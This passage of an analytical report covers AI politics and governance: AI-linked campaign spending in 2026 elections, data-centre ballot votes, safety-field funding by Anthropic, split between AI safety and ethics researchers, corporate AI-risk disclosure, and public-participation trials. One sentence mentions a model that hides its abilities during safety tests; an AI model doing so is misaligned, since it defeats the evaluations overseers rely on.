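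A defeat is more informative when a committee has spent heavily on a candidate who should have won. Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to AI had spent $4.8 million to help her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The same article reports that Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules, spent just over $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost. One was Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman whose opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, received $300,000 of the group's support. A smaller budget can evidently be effective in the right race, though other factors also hurt those two candidates.

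Political spending doesn't guarantee loyalty, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Its donors may still get what they need from a few well-placed allies in Congress. A federal law needs both houses and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, so those allies can block or weaken a bill that a majority supports.

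### What voters decided about data centres

Americans voted on data centres in local ballots, and nearly every community chose new limits. Reported totals differ because sources counted at different times and included different measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written for developers and investors after all the results were in, counts 41 measures in ten states on 3 November, with 40 results in favour of limits. Hiscott and Hendrycks give 44 out of 45. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that by the day after the vote, the elections website Ballotpedia had counted results in favour of limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026.

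The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects, as reported in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

Only some of the remaining measures banned data centres, including those in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, where about three quarters of voters approved. Others only required public approval, lasted for a limited time such as 180 days, or applied above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electricity demand. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. That is about half the total, so a single state's politics had a large effect on what looked like a national result.

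The voters' reasons were mostly local. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said people on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80% of voters chose restrictions. Voters elsewhere cared about water, noise, farmland and having a say in local decisions.

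These results therefore don't measure concern about risks from AI itself. A yes vote may combine several worries that the ballot doesn't separate. Someone who uses a chatbot every day without fearing it can still vote against a data centre that might raise their electricity bill. People terrified of losing control of AI had nothing to vote on if their town had no measure.

Exit polls are only slightly better. In an NBC poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. Hiscott and Hendrycks, whose organisation would gain from a different reading, acknowledge that more voters cited other matters, such as corruption and the cost of living. Two thirds told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. This measures worry about AI more directly, but it doesn't show whether people were thinking of job losses,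 chatbots or human extinction.

The local votes could still affect AI development more than any open letter has. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Developers would then have less computing power for training and running models, whatever the voters' motives. But the estimate is a warning to investors, and companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute mentions Google's planned $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

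Money probably did not decide these votes. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local citizens' campaigns by about 100 to 1. The exact ratio is unreliable because it comes from one side and the group doesn't specify which spending it covers. But residents, rather than officials, had started more than half the measures, and they won almost everywhere.

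### Does Anthropic's money keep critics quiet?

Campaigners who want to influence a laboratory or a national law often need years of grants, which can make them dependent on a few donors. On 24 November, six days after releasing its statement against Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety accused the company's leaders of having too much power over the AI safety field as its funders. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, called Anthropic's leadership "roughly its sole funder" and argued that this discourages criticism.

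The Center was campaigning against the company when it made this claim, so the claim needs independent support. The Center may still be right, since an organisation that raises money in the field should know something about who gives it. Checking the claim first requires deciding which donors to count. Wilcox calls Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy helps fund Tarbell, an early backer of Anthropic. Moskovitz is an investor in Anthropic and not one of its leaders, so strictly speaking his grants are evidence against the "sole funder" claim. But the distinction might not matter to a grantee worried about offending people who own part of Anthropic.

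A researcher could test the claim by adding up one year's grants to AI safety groups from every large foundation, including the direct gifts that donors or recipients disclose, and working out how much of each donor's wealth depends on Anthropic. Nobody appears to have published such a count. It would also miss the effect of future funding, since a charity may hold back because of money it hopes to get later. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the share sale in November made it easier to turn such pledges into grants. Past records could therefore understate how dependent the field is becoming.

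There is evidence against a strong version of the charge where criticism is concerned, because people who lead AI safety organisations do criticise Anthropic in public. Tegmark signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, as did Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution; and Tim Estes, who chairs the Alliance for a Better Future.

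Amodei's long reply to his critic Nathan Calvin also suggests he is willing to argue in public, and thezvi asked for more replies like it. Amodei mentioned in the reply a recent contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. The reply came before the Center's accusation, which no large funder appears to have answered publicly.

But the critics who spoke up are mostly well known, and some run organisations with other supporters. A researcher at a three-person charity whose only grant runs out in March is in a weaker position, and if she decides not to sign, others probably won't know why. An anonymous survey of whether grantees had kept quiet about a company to protect their funding would be better evidence than a list of people who spoke up.

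Money can influence even an honest safety group, because funders can affect a field by choosing which subjects to support. A proposal to work with companies on testing, for example, might get a grant more easily than a plan to sue them. Other people can also influence funders, as OpenAI's staff did when they got Brockman to withdraw his gift.

### What small groups can't afford

Small budgets limit what groups can do even when no donor disapproves of them. One hub for AI safety resources, run mostly by volunteers, receives about $100,000 a year from a single grantmaker, which covers one full-time salary, one part-time salary and costs such as web hosting. The two networks' spending on the Bores race was more than 200 times the hub's annual funding.

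Paid staff make the most difference. A volunteer with a job can join a march on Saturday, but officials hold hearings during the working week, and a draft law can run to hundreds of pages. Companies and large think-tanks employ people to read it, while a volunteer group may find the clause that matters to its members only after the deadline for comments. Volunteers who give evidence in another city may also have to pay for travel and take unpaid leave.

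Research is even harder to do without money. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an older survey of the field, lists staff, computing power, equipment and offices among researchers' expenses, and notes that people already working on AI safety may have to stop for lack of funds. An outside group that wants to check a company's claim about a frontier model also needs access to the model. Without it, the group has to rely on the company's own report or test whatever version is publicly available.

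Short grants probably favour groups that funders already know. A new organisation with money for only a year has to hire someone, produce results and apply again almost at once, and good candidates may not leave a secure job for such a short contract. Funders with many applications and little time can more safely renew a grant to a group they know than investigate a new one. A church network in Nairobi, for example, could lose out without any prejudice on the funder's part, because it has no previous grant to point to and may know nobody who could recommend it.

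The groups behind the data-centre campaigns avoided some of these problems because they began with other issues. Black Voters Matter already had organisers who knocked on doors. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution and Young, Gifted & Green challenged pollution from an xAI facility as part of a much older fight over who has to live beside industry. Before the first data centre arrived, these groups had members and local knowledge that a new AI campaign would need years and a good deal of money to build.

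## Which researchers and firms stay out, by papers, reports and interviews

Some groups that take little part in work on AI risks have plenty of knowledge or money. University researchers who study biased or intrusive AI know a lot about how it harms people, but they rarely write papers with researchers who call their subject AI safety. Large companies that use AI without building it could afford tests and staff, and they see what goes wrong in ordinary business. Papers and company reports are better evidence of how rarely these groups engage than of why.

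### Safety and ethics researchers as co-authors

AI safety research is mostly about keeping powerful systems reliable and under control, and part of it concerns human extinction. AI ethics research is mostly about fairness, accountability and the harm that existing systems do to particular groups. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often researchers in the two fields publish together. They took 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched for keywords typical of each field, and used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else. Of the remaining 6,442, about 45% had only safety keywords, 46% had only ethics keywords, and 9.5% had both and counted as mixed. They sorted the authors the same way.

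Roytburg and Miller then linked every two authors who had written a paper together and calculated what share of the links joined people from the same community. Suppose a network had ten links, of which five joined two safety researchers, three joined two ethics researchers, and two joined one of each. Eight links, or 80%, would stay inside a community. The share would be 71% for safety researchers (five of the seven links that involve them) and 60% for ethics researchers (three of five). Both are below 80% because each community's total includes the two links between communities, while the overall total counts them only once.

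Safety and ethics researchers mostly co-author with others in their own community. Overall, 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed inside a community, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall share would have been roughly half if researchers had ignored the divide when choosing co-authors.

But 83.1% probably overstates the separation between the fields. The network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them were mixed. The three percentages are exactly what one would get with no mixed category, so Roytburg and Miller appear to have either left out mixed authors' links or assigned those authors to one side. Either choice would hide contact between the fields. If the invented network had ten more links involving people who work on both subjects, leaving them out would keep the share at 80%, while counting them as contact would halve it. However, a single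 keyword from the other field's list could make an author mixed, so some of this contact may be slight.

Few people connect the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of these chains, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%. (The paper's abstract gives a similar result for 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) However, prolific co-authors are central to most research networks. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, so only about five percentage points are specific to this divide.

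Ethics researchers are also far from each other in the co-authorship network. A chain of at most five steps connected 15% of pairs of ethics researchers, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field. AI ethics therefore looks more like many small groups than a single rival camp, and a safety organisation that wanted to work with "the ethics community" would have no obvious person to contact.

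### Papers that discuss the other field

Researchers can learn from each other's work without writing papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked for signs of this in the text of 3,555 papers collected up to July 2025. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combined ideas from both fields. The model gave 95.4% of the papers low scores on both.

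Only 163 papers did better on either score. Of these, 72 combined ideas from both fields without really discussing the other side's positions, 59 combined ideas and discussed those positions, and 32 mainly argued against the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach (1.48% compared with 0.34%), for instance by arguing that fears of losing control are based on AI working better than it often does. Safety papers were more likely to mention ethics than ethics papers were to mention safety, but usually only in passing.

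Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal, which their evidence doesn't establish. A paper about noisy images may have no reason to discuss racial bias. The smaller numbers are also uncertain, because the model's scores at first agreed only moderately with the researchers' own. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings, so the second comparison was less independent than the first.

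Work that combines the two fields is most often about whose values an AI system should follow. It almost never covers technical robustness, which none of the 59 papers combining both fields addressed. Researchers in both fields doubt that current tests of AI measure what they are supposed to, but they rarely develop that criticism together.

Inviting both sides to advise on a report can bring them together more easily than a joint paper, because advisers can comment on the same draft without first agreeing on a method or sharing credit. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who warn of losing control of AI, as well as Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who criticises exaggerated claims about AI.

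### How the safety community formed

The AI safety community developed largely around its own institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the early 2000s. The community drew on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and on the study of threats to humanity's existence. People used the same network to meet on web forums, join student reading groups, get career advice, find work, make forecasts about AI, share technical research and compete for prizes.

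Funding made the network grow faster. In 2022, the Future Fund, the grantmaker associated with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed many of the network's organisations and projects. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community carried on. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes rules to make safety research easier for outsiders to check, reports that Ahmed and colleagues observed a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. That helps members work quickly but puts researchers with no contacts in the network at a disadvantage. Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in the same depth, so their work doesn't show whether that field is easier to enter.

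Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that presenting AI safety mainly as preventing extinction could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They say it could also mislead the public and make people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers from a search that ended in November 2023. The most common subject was AI that copes badly with noisy or unusual data, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly.

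Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review shows that many researchers already do work that could count as AI safety. They did not ask researchers why they stayed away from the field, so the review doesn't show that the narrow picture of AI safety discouraged anyone. Their method also favoured a broad result, because they searched for words such as "robust", which engineers use in many contexts, and left out the forums and most of the unreviewed papers where people worried about extinction often publish.

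Who counts as an outsider depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that any project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. On the simple view, someone who audits hiring software for discrimination is a safety researcher, even if she knows no one else in the field.

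In an interview for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics dismissed AI safety work as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. These are two people's impressions of their colleagues, but they suggest that reputation was one reason academics stayed out, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue. Students now seem much less wary. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

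### The safety community's replies

Safety researchers say they had good reasons to build their own institutions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when models change quickly. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI said university computer science isn't set up to pay for the computing power and engineers that frontier models need. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said he has to vet strangers when he recruits but already knows what his acquaintances can do.

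Speed is a good reason to publish early online, but not to avoid outside reviewers afterwards. The cost of computing explains why some experiments happen in companies, but much useful research, such as auditing a welfare agency's software, doesn't require training a frontier model. Recruiting acquaintances saves the employer time but disadvantages applicants who know nobody. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, which supports the critics' point.

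Working apart can also waste some of the time it saves. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety sometimes reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with language-processing conferences. The technologist Eric Drexler thinks safety researchers too readily assume that capable AI will behave like an animal struggling to survive, which he says leaves them with "a dangerously narrow frame". Outsiders are more likely to question such an assumption than people who learned it within the field.

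Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety, so the outlet had little to gain from criticising the field. This makes its article somewhat more credible.

### What the largest companies say about AI risks

Companies that use AI are now too numerous to leave out of cooperation on AI risks. Census figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) show that AI use among American companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August.

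In a study dated October 2026, Saeri and colleagues examined the 100 largest listed companies in the world and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 public documents, mostly in January and February 2026, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms related to AI and its risks. A language model then labelled passages that acknowledged any of 24 risks, which 272 experts had rated in the earlier survey, and a human reviewer made the final decision for each company and risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it didn't say what it was doing about it.

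Of the 100 largest companies, 68 named at least one AI risk and 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks. At least three companies therefore reported measures without naming any of the risks. Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each measure to a risk, but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail. They estimate that only 38% of the 1,000 largest companies named any risk, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points either way.

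| Risk | Named by the 100 largest companies | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Less value placed on human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| AI acting against human goals | 2% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe races between developers | 0% | 0.9% |
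| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% |

Among the 100 largest companies, the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet and Alibaba, named an average of 8.1 risks each, while the other 87 named about two each. At least 11 of the 13 developers named some risk, which means that between 55 and 57 of the other companies did too. Most very large companies that don't develop general-purpose AI therefore mention AI risks, but only a few risks each. Many of these companies build specialised AI for their own business, so the study has no separate result for companies that only use AI.

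Companies were more likely to name a risk if experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it. But even where experts considered a sector extremely vulnerable, companies did not mention 77% of the risks. They were no more likely to name the risks that experts rated most severe, or those that experts held them most responsible for addressing. Among the 13 developers, 11 named discrimination, but only two named AI acting against human goals.

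Self-interest explains much of this pattern. Companies use annual reports to warn investors about what could cost the company money, and a discrimination lawsuit clearly could. A supermarket chain has no such reason to discuss races between AI developers. The omission of unemployment is more telling, because many of these companies employ huge numbers of people and could replace some of them with AI. Most Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities, but only three of the 100 largest companies named this risk.

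The results describe the public record before the Hugging Face breach, and companies may write more about AI risks in their next annual reports. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was listed on a stock market when Saeri and colleagues chose the sample. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the analysis.

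### What companies keep private

Public documents are a poor guide to what happens inside a company. A bank might test its lending software carefully and say nothing, to avoid helping competitors or inviting criticism. Another might publish principles that its managers never read. Saeri and colleagues emailed companies in June 2026 to ask for corrections and missing documents. The emails reached 173 companies, and 16 replied. The researchers leave surveys and interviews of companies to future work.

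An interviewer could ask a company's head of risk whether the company keeps an internal list of AI risks, and whether anyone has invited it to help with joint tests or standards. The second question matters because companies that use AI are also missing from the expert discussions. The 14 companies that reviewed drafts of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) include Anthropic, Microsoft and Deloitte, but no bank, supermarket or carmaker. The list doesn't show whether such companies declined or were never invited. Large companies can afford to take part, so access and priorities are likelier explanations than a lack of money.

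Research papers also leave out private work, because companies decide what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke to Transformer anonymously for fear of retaliation, described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for anything unflattering. He said researchers avoided some projects because they expected the company to block publication. Counts of published papers miss studies that were never started, and one former employee's account isn't enough to estimate how many there were.

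## What trials of public participation changed

Companies, governments and researchers have asked people beyond the usual experts and officials how AI should work. They often took great care in choosing participants but were less clear about how they would use the answers. It therefore helps to check who took part in each trial, how the organisers chose them, what they were asked, and whether the answers changed any decisions.

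### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein published a "ladder" of citizen participation, based on federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods. Its eight rungs rank participation by how much power it gives citizens.

| Rungs, from lowest to highest | What people get |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Organisers try to win people over or treat their objections as the problem |
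| Informing, consultation, placation | People hear about plans, give their views or get a few advisory seats, but others decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | People share the decision, hold most of the votes or run the programme themselves |

Arnstein called the middle group of rungs tokenism. This harsh-sounding term can apply even to an honest consultation that produces good advice, because the ladder ranks only how much power participants have. A trial can also sit on different rungs for different decisions.

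### Collective Constitutional AI, step by step

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Their aim was to explore how democratic processes could influence AI development, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*.

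The trial built on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a "constitution". According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the trial used this method because people can read and propose written principles, which gives the public a direct way to steer the model.

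For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company and matched them to the American population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because the company's tools did not allow it. They also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Pew found that people with less education knew less about AI and worried more, so the filter may have removed some of the most worried people.

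Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

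To choose among these, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to more than 1,002, so one of the figures must count something different.) The score multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees with a statement:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

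Suppose 99% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 82% of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.495 and fail to meet the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off to yield 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses the objection, because a large group can't simply outvote a smaller one that thinks differently. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. If disabled people made up 5% of each group, a statement that all of them rejected and everyone else liked would still score about 0.90.

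The score also favours easy questions. Participants mostly agreed, and the typical statement split them roughly seven to one. The constitution left out statements that divided them, so it offered little guidance on the subjects where a company most needs it. It also did not settle what the model should do when two of its principles conflict.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

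| Measure | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 (± 9.1) | 8.0 (± 9.2) |
| Harm, as rated by people | 0.0 (± 8.9) | 22.0 (± 8.9) |
| Social bias, on nine dimensions | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

The public's rules therefore did not make the model less capable, and they appear to have made it less biased. The harm result is hard to interpret because the paper labels the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another. Either way, a 22-point gap on this kind of scale means raters would prefer one model only about 53% of the time.

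On political questions, the public's model gave answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to answer more often, in line with the public's evident wish for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shares their opinions.

None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a given principle. The best evidence is a set of example answers. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, and the other model refused to answer. Five of the seven researchers worked for Anthropic, but the team published the votes and its calculations for others to check.

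The exercise changed Anthropic's product slightly. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respecting people with disabilities, drawn from this trial. Participants' votes largely determined the rules of an experimental model, but Anthropic decided which of their ideas to adopt in the model that customers used, which puts the trial on the consultation rung.

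### Other trials by companies and governments

Most of the other large trials belong on the same rung.

| Trial | Who took part | What they were asked | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams chosen from applicants | How could the public help set rules for AI? | Consultation |
| Meta's community forum, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How should chatbots advise and interact with people? | Consultation |
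| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lottery | What part should AI play in Europe? | Consultation |
| Online consultation before the Paris summit, 2024 | Over 10,000 volunteers | How can AI serve the public good? | Consultation |
| EU code of practice, 2024–2025 | Companies, academics and civil society | What should developers of general-purpose AI have to do? | Partnership for developers, consultation for others |

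OpenAI gave each of its ten teams $100,000 and said from the start that the experiments would not bind its decisions. The teams tested methods, including ways to run discussions online and turn the results into rules. In January 2024 the company announced a team to continue the work. In August 2025 it compared the views of about 1,000 people with its written rules for model behaviour and adopted some changes. As with Claude 3, people outside the company influenced some details of its rules, and staff chose which ones.

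Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. This gave them far more opportunity to think than voting on a website does. Meta said the results would inform its work, but it doesn't appear to have named any product rule it changed because of them.

Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, about 50 times as many people as took part in the 2023 trial (Anthropic, 2026). In the survey, 64% feared that AI would lead to job losses, and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. The survey probably gives a better picture of public opinion than the trial, but its respondents described their hopes and fears, whereas the trial's participants wrote rules that the researchers used to train a model.

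Belgium's panel was a small citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lottery to mirror the population hear evidence and make recommendations. It met over three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. By then, EU negotiators had agreed on the main content of the AI Act, the law that most affected the panel's subject, so the panel's recommendations could have influenced only how officials applied the law or what they did next.

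The French consultation let anyone propose ideas and vote on other people's. The organisers passed the results to the summit, but participants had no say in whether governments accepted them. Written submissions to the UN Dialogue give contributors the same level of influence.

The EU code is a stronger case because the exercise produced a text that companies use. The code explains how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act. ITU counts almost 430 submissions from industry, academia and civil society in late 2024, and credits them with shaping the text and the plan for monitoring it. The count doesn't show whose submissions mattered, and finding out would require comparing successive drafts with what each group had asked for.

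Independent experts drafted the code and published it in July 2025, but developers could choose whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Charities could comment at the same length as companies, but the code could work without charities' signatures. The drafters therefore had a practical reason to listen to developers that they didn't have for anyone else.

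### What happens inside firms

Large public trials are unusual. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice with what companies ordinarily do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups, then surveyed 130 people who develop AI and interviewed ten of them.

Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended participation as a way to shift decision-making power towards the people AI affects, and 22 as a way to anticipate risks. Developers mostly had other reasons for involving people. About 58% did so to understand people's needs and 48% to make the product easier to use, while only 11% wanted to give affected people a say.

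Only 4% of the developers had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. And 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved any of them. Developers who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group.

Timing also limited people's influence. Companies mainly brought in outsiders to test prototypes or check ease of use, after managers had decided what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees had seen a company set a system's purpose together with its users. Involvement at this stage is at best consultation on a narrow question, such as whether a button is confusing. It comes too late for people to argue, for example, that a landlord shouldn't score tenants by algorithm at all.

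Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven mentioned conflicts with what managers or colleagues already believed. One feared that "we're going to get answers we don't want". Staff later had difficulty persuading colleagues to act on what they had heard.

The sample is not representative, because most respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the interviewees had volunteered to say more. People who volunteer to discuss participation probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so practice elsewhere could be worse. Academic projects don't seem to do much better. Kallina and colleagues cite a study that placed recent academic projects on Arnstein's ladder and found that they rarely gave participants power over the main decisions.

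### A welfare tool in a Dutch city

A much smaller trial shows what people outside a technical team can contribute. Some Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use so that residents can hold the cities to account. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined one city's entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The tool applies rules based on the law, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

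The eight participants were city staff, people from civil society organisations, and ombudsmen, who investigate residents' complaints about the city. After interviews and surveys that introduced them to the tool and the register, they drew maps of the whole system, including the people and procedures around the software. The researchers then used the maps to look for places where nobody has adequate control, using a safety analysis method from industries such as aviation.

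This revealed hazards that the register alone did not show. People could wrongly lose benefits, the system could get worse over time, and residents might be unable to contest a mistake. Complaint handlers are well placed to notice the last of these because they meet people who couldn't get a decision changed.

The participants helped build the analysis, which is close to partnership within the study. But the study gave them no power over the city's tool, so it was a consultation on that tool. The ombudsmen have more influence through their jobs, since the city must cooperate with their investigations. The researchers did not recruit benefit claimants as a group, and eight people in one city are too few to show that the method would work elsewhere.

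### How governments include civil society

The Global Index on Responsible AI compares 135 countries and jurisdictions, using public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. One of its indicators covers how governments include civil society in AI policy. It has three parts: whether the government consulted civil society while drafting its national AI policy, whether the policy gives civil society a continuing role, and whether any such arrangement is working in practice (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026, *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*).

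The results appear in Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*. Of the 135 countries, 73 had a national AI policy or an equivalent. Civil society groups had a say in drafting 37 of these policies, about half, and 25 gave them a continuing role in participation or oversight. Forty countries had a working arrangement of some kind, such as an advisory body with seats for civil society or a role in auditing the government's own AI. (The report's summary gives 36.)

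So governments more often consult civil society once than give it a lasting role. If officials can ignore the advice, an advisory seat is what Arnstein called placation, whereas a role in audits could come closer to partnership. The index can't reliably distinguish the two, because it records whether an arrangement exists and operates but not whether it changes anything. It may also miss arrangements in countries that publish little.

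A country's overall rank is a very weak measure of participation, because civil society engagement makes up only 2% of the total score under the published weights. Latvia ranks ninth overall with 12.5 out of 100 on this indicator, while Ukraine ranks 44th with 66.8. Even this indicator mostly reflects what civil society groups do on their own initiative.

Broad consultation on a national policy can still leave out the people who will implement it. In *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026) analysed Ghana's AI strategy for 2025 to 2035, which makes education a major pillar. They found its plans for skills and AI literacy stronger than its provisions for shared governance or teachers' own judgment. They studied only the document, not how it was drafted, so teachers may have had more influence than the text suggests.

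### Do ordinary people know enough?

The usual objection to public participation is that most people lack the knowledge to judge AI risks. The 2023 Anthropic trial offers some support for this. In the pilots, people who knew nothing about generative AI gave unusable answers even after the researchers tried to teach them about it. Some participants in the main trial also asked for things a constitution couldn't deliver, such as a chatbot that reports crimes.

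But those participants had little opportunity to learn, because they voted on a website without hearing from experts or arguing with each other. People do learn when they get that opportunity. In 1994, about 300 randomly chosen British people spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime with each other and with experts and politicians. They answered factual questions better afterwards, and many changed their views on punishment. People might need longer to learn as much about AI, which is less familiar than crime, and learning some facts wouldn't make them experts.

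How much participants need to know also depends on the question. A citizens' panel could not check whether a safety test would catch a model that hides its abilities, but it could judge how much risk is acceptable in return for cheaper medicine, or who should pay when a system does harm. Expertise in machine learning doesn't settle those last two questions, and the experts disagree about them too. The Dutch study also suggests this, because participants who knew about complaints and welfare offices identified dangers that the official description had missed.

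A well-designed panel would therefore have specialists answer the technical questions, and members of the public would question those specialists before deciding on the trade-offs. The public's judgment would still depend on which specialists the organisers invited. A panel that heard only from a company's own staff could learn a lot and still form a one-sided view.

### Who says yes, and who sets the question

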